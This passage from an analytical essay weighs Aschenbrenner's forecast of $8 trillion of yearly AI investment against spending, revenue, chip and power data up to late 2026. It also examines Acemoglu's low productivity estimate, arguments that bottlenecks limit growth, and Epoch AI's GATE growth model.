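Spending of around $1 trillion a year requires only that the first premise hold and that ordinary products such as the Office add-on sell well. Aschenbrenner admits that beyond $100 billion of revenue at one company, "it gets harder to see the contours," and at that point he turns to AGI. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so an AI that could do even a fraction of their work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. The $8 trillion therefore depends on the second and third premises. Under Cahn's rule, steady spending at that level requires revenue of about $16 trillion a year, nearly a third of the world's wage bill.

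Aschenbrenner treats the third premise as a consequence of the second. In a footnote he concedes that companies may be slow to adopt AI models that fall short of AGI, because using them means reorganizing the work. But he expects the delay to shrink once a company can add an AI the way it adds a new colleague, without changing anything else. Inferring the third premise from the second is the weakest step in the argument, because competition could hold the price of an AI colleague far below a human wage, and some customers would still want a person to take responsibility for the work.

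Aschenbrenner also suggested that the US government might pay for the clusters if AI became a matter of national security, and that it would not need a financial return. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not come true. By then, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the leading laboratories had not merged into a national project.

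Investors could also pay for a while based on their expectations. But the essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding will stop growing fast enough to sustain the current pace.

### The record to late 2026

Investment started slightly below the forecast and then overtook it. In 2024 the five hyperscalers spent $71 billion more than in 2022, before the boom, so with smaller and foreign companies included, AI investment was probably near the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range of $100–200 billion. In 2025 they spent $226 billion more than in 2022, and smaller American data center owners added another $38 billion, which together is close to the roughly $275 billion his path implies. Goldman Sachs' worldwide estimate for 2026 is $1 trillion, double his figure.

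| | Forecast for 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment | $500 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Yearly AI revenue at one company | $100 billion by the middle of the year | $68 billion at Anthropic, $50 billion at OpenAI |
| Chips shipped, in H100 equivalents | tens of millions | roughly 24 million |
| Power for all AI | about 24 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts of capacity by late 2025 |
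| Growth of the largest site | tenfold every two years | about fivefold every two years |

AI revenue is slightly behind Aschenbrenner's forecast. Microsoft reached the first milestone on time, reporting AI revenue of $13 billion a year in January 2025. OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $2 billion in February 2024 to $50 billion in November 2026, doubling every seven months. Had it doubled every six months, it would now be about $90 billion. Anthropic has grown faster than Aschenbrenner's trend, and another quarter like its last would bring it to an annual pace of $100 billion around the end of the year, six months behind schedule. The delay still matters because investment came early, and companies are spending twice what he forecast while earning less revenue than he expected.

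Chip sales initially fell short of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts a little over 15 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide up to about the end of 2025. If the total had been growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for earlier years, companies bought about 4 million in 2024, compared with the 5 to 10 million Aschenbrenner forecast, and between 8 and 9 million in 2025. Compute capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, companies will have added about 24 million in 2026, which is at the low end of the "tens of millions" he forecast.

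They paid about $1 trillion for it, or some $40,000 for each H100's worth of capacity. Aschenbrenner's 2024 numbers work out to about $20,000. The difference is partly because companies pay for land and buildings before the chips arrive, and partly because of the price of memory. His forecast of spending has been more accurate than his forecast of how much would be built.

AI's power use is ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) reports a Stanford estimate that the world's AI data centers had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity in late 2025, including 11.8 gigawatts for the chips themselves. At full capacity, they would use the equivalent of about 6 percent of US electricity production, a level Aschenbrenner expected after 2026. Data centers rarely run at full capacity, but even at 60 percent they would have used close to 4 percent, compared with the roughly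 3 percent his forecast implies for 2025.

The largest sites have grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. In mid-2025 the biggest clusters had between 100,000 and 200,000 chips, while his trend implied about 300,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a record of 1 gigawatt in 2026 would rise to about 28 gigawatts by 2030, well short of the 100 he forecast. This is only limited evidence against the $8 trillion forecast, because companies can spread their chips over many sites, and most chips will serve customers instead of training models.

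Getting from $1 trillion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030 would require growth of 68 percent a year. The five hyperscalers' capex grew by 69 percent in 2025 and is on course to nearly double in 2026, but the forecasts for 2027 imply growth of only 45 to 55 percent. The $2 trillion for 2028 is feasible, since it requires growth of just 41 percent a year. Spending would then have to quadruple in two years, from a level that few companies could still pay for out of their own profits.

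Aschenbrenner has also bet on his forecast through a hedge fund, named Situational Awareness after the essay, which invested in memory makers, data center companies and later Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that the fund had grown to $45 billion and had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives its earlier size as more than $20 billion. In July 2026 investors began to worry about AI spending without clear returns, and some memory stocks fell by 30 percent. The fund's banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its public holdings to its competitor Citadel at a discount. It lost 67 percent in a month and was left with about $10 billion, though it was still up 80 percent for the year.

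The Decoder's headline, *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, is fair, since the market recovered soon afterwards. The episode is also a small example of the danger Amodei described for laboratories, that they could be right about AI but run out of money first. Aschenbrenner's fund also gives him a reason to want others to believe the forecast, although he published it before he had a record as an investor.

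### From dollars to gigawatts

Whether anyone could build $8 trillion worth of data centers in a year depends first on how many gigawatts that money buys. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and estimates of the price per gigawatt of data center differ by a factor of three.

| AI investment in a year | New capacity at $12.5 billion per gigawatt | New capacity at $40 billion per gigawatt |
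|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 80 gigawatts | 25 gigawatts |
| $2 trillion | 160 gigawatts | 50 gigawatts |
| $8 trillion | 640 gigawatts | 200 gigawatts |

Power plants in the United States have a total capacity of around 1,200 gigawatts, and in 2023 they produced 477 gigawatts on average. At the low price, the data centers bought in 2030 alone could use more electricity than the country produces, and at the high price about two-fifths of it.

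The low price is close to what Aschenbrenner assumed for 2030, when a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost $1 trillion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. His starting point was the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost about $500 million and drew 10 megawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. He expected a dollar to buy about 35 percent more computing each year, while the power needed for a given amount of computing stayed the same. A gigawatt of hardware would therefore do as much computing in 2030 as in 2022, at a fraction of the cost.

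In 2024 Epoch AI made a milder version of the same assumption. It estimated that H100 chips cost about $17 billion per gigawatt, excluding buildings and networks. It expected chips' computing per dollar to double every two years and their computing per watt to double every three. By 2030 a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power as in 2024, so the chips for one gigawatt would cost half as much.

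The price per gigawatt has not fallen that way. Goldman Sachs' figures for 2026 and 2027 are $1.73 trillion for about 41 gigawatts, or $42 billion per gigawatt. Stargate's budget works out to as much as $55 billion per gigawatt. An Epoch AI study from April 2025, described in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, gives a lower figure. It projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, or about $22 billion per gigawatt.

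Scarcity probably explains much of the difference. A company that can't get more electricity will pay extra for chips that do more with each watt. Expensive memory also raises chip prices. Aschenbrenner mentioned that designs might become more efficient and prices might rise, but he left both out of his estimate. If both persist, spending of $8 trillion a year would be easier to power but would buy much less AI than he expected.

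The new hardware would still need an enormous amount of electricity. If investment grew by the same percentage each year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030, companies would spend about $17 trillion from 2027 through 2030. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would add around 430 gigawatts of demand, nearly as much as the United States now produces on average. At $12.5 billion, it would add almost 1,400 gigawatts, more than all the country's power plants could supply.

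### Can the power industry supply it?

Aschenbrenner thought that power would be the tightest constraint and that natural gas would relieve it. By his estimate, a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in less than a year. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price, and would take about two years to build.

The drilling estimate has shown no obvious problems so far, and companies did turn to gas. Dubach lists ten gas plants that Meta ordered for a data center in Louisiana, a 5-gigawatt project in Texas in which Microsoft is a partner, and more than 250 gigawatts of planned gas capacity across the country. But the wait for large gas turbines has reached six years, and manufacturers have sold their production through 2027. A company that orders one now may not receive it until after 2030. It can use smaller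 generators, or solar panels and batteries, but it would need unprecedented quantities of these too. During the gas boom of the 2000s, the United States added about 25 gigawatts of gas plants a year. At that pace, adding 200 gigawatts would take eight years.

Connecting the plants takes time as well. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, gives about ten years for a new transmission line, an average of five years to connect a new plant to the grid, and up to two years to get a transformer delivered. Data center owners could pay several times the roughly $1 billion per gigawatt that a gas plant cost in 2024 and still spend little compared with the cost of the chips, but the extra money would shorten these waits only partly.

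Epoch AI studied how large a single training run could become by 2030, considering four possible limits. (GPT-4 is the unit here, and the multiples are rounded.)

| Limit | Largest possible training run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Time for signals to pass through the chips | 150,000 to 5 million times |

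It concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's was likely to be possible, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. Its power estimates were deliberately cautious, since they relied on growth that utilities and analysts were already planning for. They put the capacity of American AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts in 2030. AI data centers worldwide had that much by the end of 2025, so the estimate now looks too low.

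A year later, Epoch AI was more confident. In *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, it expected current trends to continue to 2030. The accompanying summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says that power is unlikely to hold AI back before 2028 and seems manageable after that. Companies can divide a training run among several sites, each with its own power supply. In a joint paper with EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

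The trends that Epoch AI extends lead to a much smaller buildout than Aschenbrenner's, although people sometimes cite these reports as evidence that forecasts like his face no physical obstacle. Epoch AI projects that the largest cluster in 2030 will cost about $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts, compared with $1 trillion and 100 gigawatts in his forecast. It projects that all AI data centers together will use 1.2 percent of the world's electricity, or 2.4 percent if their consumption doubles every year. The $8 trillion path would require about 14 percent even at the high price per gigawatt, if the data centers ran at full power. Epoch AI warned in 2024 that supplying much more than 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort.

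### Chips, memory and data

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, AI in 2030 would need four times as many advanced silicon wafers as TSMC could make in 2024. He thought TSMC would have to build dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and that the total cost, including memory and other parts, could exceed $1 trillion.

TSMC has never expanded that quickly. Its total wafer capacity grew by about 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC increased its capital spending by 50 percent a year, capacity might grow by 27 percent a year. That would roughly quadruple capacity by 2030, which would be enough for the forecast only if every advanced wafer went to AI and none to phones or laptops. In Epoch AI's main projection, about a fifth of advanced wafers go to data center chips. Better chip designs would make up some of the shortfall, since a wafer in 2030 will provide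 more computing power than one in 2024.

So far, other parts of the supply chain have run short before wafers. One is advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to roughly 75,000 at the end of 2025, and the company planned to expand it by another 60 percent in 2026. That pace is fast enough for spending of $2 trillion a year in 2028 but slightly too slow for the $8 trillion path.

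Production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, has been harder to expand. In 2024 suppliers had sold nearly all they could make until 2026, and they were increasing output partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory. Analysts then expected output to grow by about 45 percent a year, but demand grew faster. TrendForce estimates that memory now accounts for nearly half of large cloud companies' capital spending. Because higher prices raise spending without adding capacity, a shortage could bring spending closer to the $8 trillion forecast while limiting the size of the data centers.

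Training data is less of an obstacle to total spending. Epoch AI expects public human-written text to last until at least 2027, after which companies can train models on images, video and model-written text. How much models will learn from these is less certain. But running out of data would mainly limit the size of new models, and most of the chips would run existing models for customers.

The remaining constraint is time. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a data center of more than a gigawatt usually takes one to three years to build, and Meta's site in Louisiana will take four or five. Companies would therefore have to order much of the equipment for 2030, and the power plants and chip factories it requires, in 2027 and 2028. TSMC, for one, had reason to hesitate in 2024. If it built factories for $8 trillion of yearly demand and demand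 stopped at $2 trillion, most of them would sit idle.

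## Acemoglu's low estimate and the argument from bottlenecks

In spring 2024, a few weeks before Aschenbrenner published his forecast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by a total of about 0.7 percent over ten years. He won the Nobel Prize in economics that autumn for work on institutions, and his figure has become the standard low estimate. Economists often mention it together with another argument for slow growth, that the work AI can't do will hold back the rest. The two arguments are independent and have very different consequences for the companies buying the hardware.

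### How Acemoglu gets 0.7 percent

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of the paper, multiplies four numbers:

| Input | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving on labor costs in those tasks | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | about 53% | 0.66% |

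Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, rated which tasks language models could speed up, and Acemoglu weighted those tasks by wages to get the 19.9 percent. The 23 percent comes from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how much of the work that computer vision could do would be cheap enough to automate. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of output.

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, professionals finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time with ChatGPT. In the other, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. The average is 27 percent, but wages are a little over half of what these tasks cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent. The first draft used a slightly larger saving and put the TFP gain at no more than 0.71 percent in its abstract, which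 is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high. The work in both experiments was easy to learn and grade, while many of the tasks AI would take on later depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for that difference lowers the gain to about 0.55 percent. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gives that figure as Acemoglu's estimate.

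GDP rises by more than TFP because companies also invest. If they add capital in proportion to output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. With a TFP gain of 0.66 percent and a labor share of 0.57, GDP rises by 1.16 percent. With the lower TFP figure, it rises by about 0.9 percent. If AI sets off a large investment boom, Acemoglu estimates a gain of 1.4 to 1.56 percent, again over the whole decade.

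### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication follows from a result the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small cost reduction in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the reduction times the activity's share of spending.

Suppose an economy spends $100 on workers and equipment, including $4.60 on tasks that AI affects. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4 percent, it frees 66 cents' worth of workers and equipment for other work. In a competitive economy, a dollar's worth of labor or equipment produces about a dollar's worth of goods in any industry, because employers would already have moved it if it could produce more elsewhere. The freed workers and equipment therefore add 66 cents of output, or 0.66 percent.

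The theorem is exact only for small changes. When a cost falls by 90 percent instead of 14, spending shifts among the tasks, and the original shares no longer give the right answer. The theorem also covers only doing existing tasks more cheaply, so the calculation leaves out new products.

Acemoglu's result is low because of his inputs, not the theorem. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports Aghion and Bunel's result as 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

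### The same calculation with newer inputs

More is now known about each input. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses the same formula and starts from measurements of AI use. The table compares its mid-2026 values with Acemoglu's.

| | Acemoglu's ten-year forecast | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects | 19.9% | 14% |
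| Part of that work done with AI | 23% | 10% |
| Saving on labor costs | 27% | 26–36% |
| Labor's share of costs | about 53% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 0.2–0.3% |

The 14 percent covers tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work, with use that only assists a worker counted at half weight. The 10 percent is a rough inference from Census Bureau surveys of companies. The saving is the least well supported number, because Korinek and colleagues assume it from field trials and nobody has measured it across the economy.

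If these inputs are right, AI has already delivered between a third and nearly half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. Productivity statistics can't confirm this, because 0.3 percent spread over two years is too small to detect. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how intensively people and machines are used. US labor productivity grew by just 0.2 percent on this measure over the year to late 2025.

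Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows which of them matters most for the ten-year forecast.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI could affect 50 percent of work | 1.7% |
| Each year of model progress cuts task time by a further 8 percent | 1.7% |
| Companies use AI for all the work it could affect | 2.9% |
| All three | 18% |

The 50 percent figure is near the upper end of the ratings that Acemoglu took his 19.9 percent from. The 8 percent comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with older and newer language models. Over ten years, that rate would raise the labor saving from 27 percent to 68 percent.

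Changing the figure for actual use raises or lowers the result most. If companies never got beyond today's 10 percent, the gain would be only 0.3 percent. But because the inputs are multiplied together, moderately more optimistic assumptions than Acemoglu's about each of them produce a far higher forecast. The 18 percent in the last row is only a rough guide, because Hulten's theorem is inaccurate for changes that large.

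Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review in May 2026 that his view had not changed much, Digital Today reports. He noted that studies had yet to find a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs, and said he was watching how AI agents develop and how easy AI applications become to use. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that a month earlier he had rejected predictions by Amodei and Altman of widespread automation within the next few years. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints an October debate in which Acemoglu granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspected that the laboratories were producing a distorted kind of intelligence, poorly adapted to the world it has to work in. His forecast now depends mainly on slow adoption and on the difficulty of the remaining tasks.

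### What unlimited productivity is worth

The argument from bottlenecks allows AI to be as good as anyone likes. Even if some tasks cost nothing at all, the economy still has to pay for the others. The formula follows from the cost of making one unit of output when tasks complement each other:

cost = (sum over tasks of share × task cost^(1 − e))^(1/(1 − e)),

where e is the elasticity of substitution, here below 1, and every task cost starts at 1. If AI makes a share s of the tasks free, their terms drop out of the sum, and the cost of output falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1 − e)). With wages and the price of capital unchanged, the same budget then buys more output by a factor of

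(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e)).

If s is 30 percent and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises to 0.7^(−2) = 2.04 times its old level. If the elasticity is zero, so that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output rises to 1.43 times its old level. That gain comes entirely from moving people and machines out of the free tasks, since the other 70 percent of the work now gets all the inputs, and 100/70 is 1.43.

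| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |

The first row uses Acemoglu's figure of 4.6 percent for the share of tasks AI will do. Making those tasks free would raise output by at least 5 percent, several times his estimate. His estimate is therefore low because he expects AI to do few tasks and to save only a modest part of their cost, not because of bottlenecks.

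The ceiling exists only if the elasticity is below 1, and nobody knows the right value. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and get much smaller gains from a similar formula. They call tasks that hold back output "weak links." In one of their examples, AI does all cognitive work, a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, and the formula gives a gain in output of about 19 percent (rounded to 18 in the paper). Automating everything that software now does, about 2 percent of GDP, would add less than 1 percent to output.

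The gains are this small because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing new. If they and the equipment they used could move to the remaining tasks at unchanged wages and capital costs, the same automation would yield a gain of 78 percent. The 19 percent gain applies to an economy in which accountants have lost their jobs and not yet become nurses or electricians. The 78 percent is closer to a long-run figure, and reaching it requires retraining and new equipment for tens of millions of people. Even if AI could do all cognitive work tomorrow, the economy would probably be somewhere in between by 2030.

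### How weak links slow an acceleration

*Past Automation and Future A.I* is mostly about growth over time. Jones and Tonetti start with a puzzle about past automation. A company replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch gains almost nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

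The same history shows that bottlenecks persist. In their data, machines did 33 percent of business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, yet growth didn't speed up. The remaining 19 percent of tasks kept nearly everyone employed and limited total output.

These percentages are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge how far companies had automated each one in each year. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

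They then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
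| Yearly decline in the share of tasks people do, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | slightly above 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | slightly above 2% | 9.6% |
| Later | 2.5% in 2075 | infinite income before 2060, if AI can do every task |

In the business version, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, income becomes infinite, at which point the model breaks down, but the result does mean explosive growth. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth never explodes and eventually falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

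Whether growth explodes depends on a single number, which they approximate as

(yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − e)) / growth rate.

The automation rate is the yearly decline in the share of tasks that people do. If the feedback from growth to automation is above 1, each round of growth produces more automation than the one before, and growth runs away. With an elasticity of 0.3, the feedback is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, for business as a whole and (0.5 + 4/0.7)/3, or about 2, for the computer industry. A higher elasticity raises the feedback. At 0.5, it would be 1.3 for business as a whole, and growth there would eventually run away too.

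The results have also changed from draft to draft. The March 2026 version has a warning on its title page that the numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. By July, growth in 2040 in the fastest case had risen from 9.6 percent to 13 percent, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

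The computer-industry version is already too optimistic about the whole economy up to 2030. It has growth of more than 4 percent from 2020 on, and none of the productivity figures Frey cites are close to that.

### Objections

Critics of Acemoglu say that he decided in advance what AI can do. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates consider only models such as GPT-4, not future ones. This is a fair criticism of at least two of his four inputs. The ratings of exposed tasks date from 2023, and the 23 percent is based on the cost of building computer vision systems, whereas a company can rent a language model by the token. The criticism weakens his result less than one might expect, because companies still use AI for so little of the work it can already help with. To change the result much, better models would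 also have to increase use, which they might do, since a model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking.

Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out new products and faster research. In his paper, he lists four ways AI could raise productivity, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* discusses. One is the creation of new tasks, but his headline figure includes nothing for it. A drug that an AI model discovers would add to GDP without making any existing task cheaper.

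Faster research could matter more than anything else in the long run. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth becomes infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But research takes time to raise productivity. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and call the result a likely lower bound.

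Critics of the argument from bottlenecks say that the bottlenecks shrink as automation spreads. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 50 percent of tasks free multiplies output by 4, and making 90 percent free multiplies it by 100. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines can do the last tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large gains come late because growth accelerates only when the vast majority of weak links disappear.

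The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fast version, the share of tasks people do initially falls by 4 percent a year. At that rate, machines would take over about 15 percent of today's human tasks in four years. For AI to take over half of them by 2030, the rate would have to be 17 percent a year, more than four times as high. In the GATE model, which also has bottlenecks, AI can automate the remaining tasks much faster.

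Physical work is the main reason to doubt that the bottlenecks will shrink that fast. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. A model that proves theorems doesn't help much with any of these, and robots would have to improve and then be built in enormous numbers. This is why some economists expect a lot from AI but forecast only moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a similar argument and forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage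 points a year, probably toward the lower end. Either forecast would be a historic boom, and both are many times Acemoglu's.

### What each argument means for the spending

If Acemoglu is right, a trillion dollars a year is too much to spend on hardware. Applied to the whole world, his 4.6 percent of work corresponds to about $2.3 trillion of the $50 trillion that employers pay in wages. If AI assists the workers who do this work and saves 27 percent of their time, employers would pay AI companies at most the value of that time, about $620 billion a year. If AI replaces the workers and costs 73 percent of their old wages, AI companies would collect $1.7 trillion. Steady hardware spending of $1 trillion a year requires $2 trillion in annual revenue, so neither amount is enough. Replacing workers would bring in enough if the world's wage bill is closer to $77 trillion, but not enough to support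 spending of $3 trillion. Acemoglu also expects this much automation only by about 2034, when most of the hardware bought today will have worn out. New products and advertising could fill part of the gap.

Bottlenecks are less of a threat to the spending, at least at first. Suppose AI can do tasks that make up 30 percent of the world economy, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI does them for a tenth of the old cost. Customers then spend about 12 percent of their income on those tasks, down from 30 percent. That is still $15 trillion a year at today's world output. At a hundredth of the old cost, they spend about $5 trillion, enough for steady capex of $2.6 trillion. The total falls to $1.7 trillion, too little to support a trillion dollars of yearly capex, only when AI does the tasks for a thousandth of the old cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold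 a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall takes less than three years.

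## GATE: a model in which $25 trillion a year of AI investment pays off

Enormous spending on AI can be justified even in an economy with bottlenecks. In March 2025 Epoch AI published GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a growth model that includes bottlenecks. With its default settings, the best plan for the world was to invest about $25 trillion in AI that year, nearly a quarter of world output. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) joins three modules in a loop. Investment buys computing capacity, computing capacity automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which pays for more computing capacity.

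### From money to effective compute

The first module measures computing in single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication. At the start of 2025, a dollar's worth of AI hardware could perform about 10^18 operations a year, and the largest training run had used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Better software lets a model reach the same skill with fewer operations, so Erdil and colleagues multiply the chips' capacity by a software efficiency factor, which starts at 1, and call the result effective compute. A software advance improves every chip already installed, unlike a better chip design, which helps only those who buy new chips.

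Money can go to chips, to research on chips or to research on software. For each kind of research, efficiency grows at a yearly rate of

θ · (efficiency)^(−φ) · (research spending)^λ.

The constant θ is set so that the formula matches recent progress, which is 27.5 percent a year for hardware and 70 percent for software. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. By default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Progress also slows as efficiency nears a ceiling, which for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level.

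Buying chips in a hurry is very expensive. If x is the capacity installed in a year as a fraction of what already exists, buyers pay

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

times the normal price. Adding 10 percent to the stock costs about a third more than normal per chip. Adding 100 percent costs ten times the normal price, and adding 200 percent costs 39 times. These adjustment costs stand for the difficulty of expanding the supply chain, where a new chip factory takes about two years to build. If $200 billion would double the stock within a year, $25 trillion would add only four and a half times the existing stock. Chips also fail or become obsolete at a rate of 30 percent a year.

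### From compute to automated tasks

AI companies use effective compute either to train models or to run them. The share of work that AI can automate starts at 10 percent and stays there until training compute passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all work, including physical work, at 10^36.5 operations. Erdil and colleagues base the 10 percent figure partly on how much of world output goes to computing, not on a count of tasks.

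A model can also solve harder problems if it runs for longer. By default, using 100,000 times as much computing on a task is as good as about 300 times as much training. With that included, the default settings imply these rounded figures:

| Automatable share | Effective size of the largest training run, compared with the start of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Begins to rise above 10% | 200 times |
| 30% | 5,000 times |
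| 50% | 100,000 times |
| 70% | 2 million times |
| 100% | 200 million times |

The 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much training advanced AI would need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. Nobody knows whether the estimate is right, and users of the online version can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI's documentation lists this number, the threshold and the returns to research among the settings that affect the results most.

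GATE uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. The compute needed per worker rises a billionfold along the scale of difficulty, from 10^15 operations a year for something like reading printed characters to 10^24 for the hardest work. At 2025 prices, the hardware for one digital worker would cost about $1 million for the hardest work and about 50 cents for a task 30 percent of the way up the scale.

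A task that AI can only just do costs more because the model has to run for much longer. In the example, this could raise the cost from 50 cents to $50,000. But the extra cost disappears as training runs grow, so work in the lower half of the scale soon becomes almost free. This helps explain why growth in GATE accelerates so early.

### From tasks to output

The third module is a standard growth model:

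output = A · K^0.35 · W^0.65.

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is total factor productivity, which never changes. W is all the work that people and digital workers do, combined across tasks:

W = (average over all tasks of (work on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

GATE sets the substitution parameter, ρ, to −0.65 by default, which gives an elasticity of about 0.61. Jones and Tonetti's model uses an elasticity of 0.3, so a scarce task is easier to make up for in GATE. Erdil and colleagues based their elasticity on published estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labor, not how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

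### A planner who knows the future

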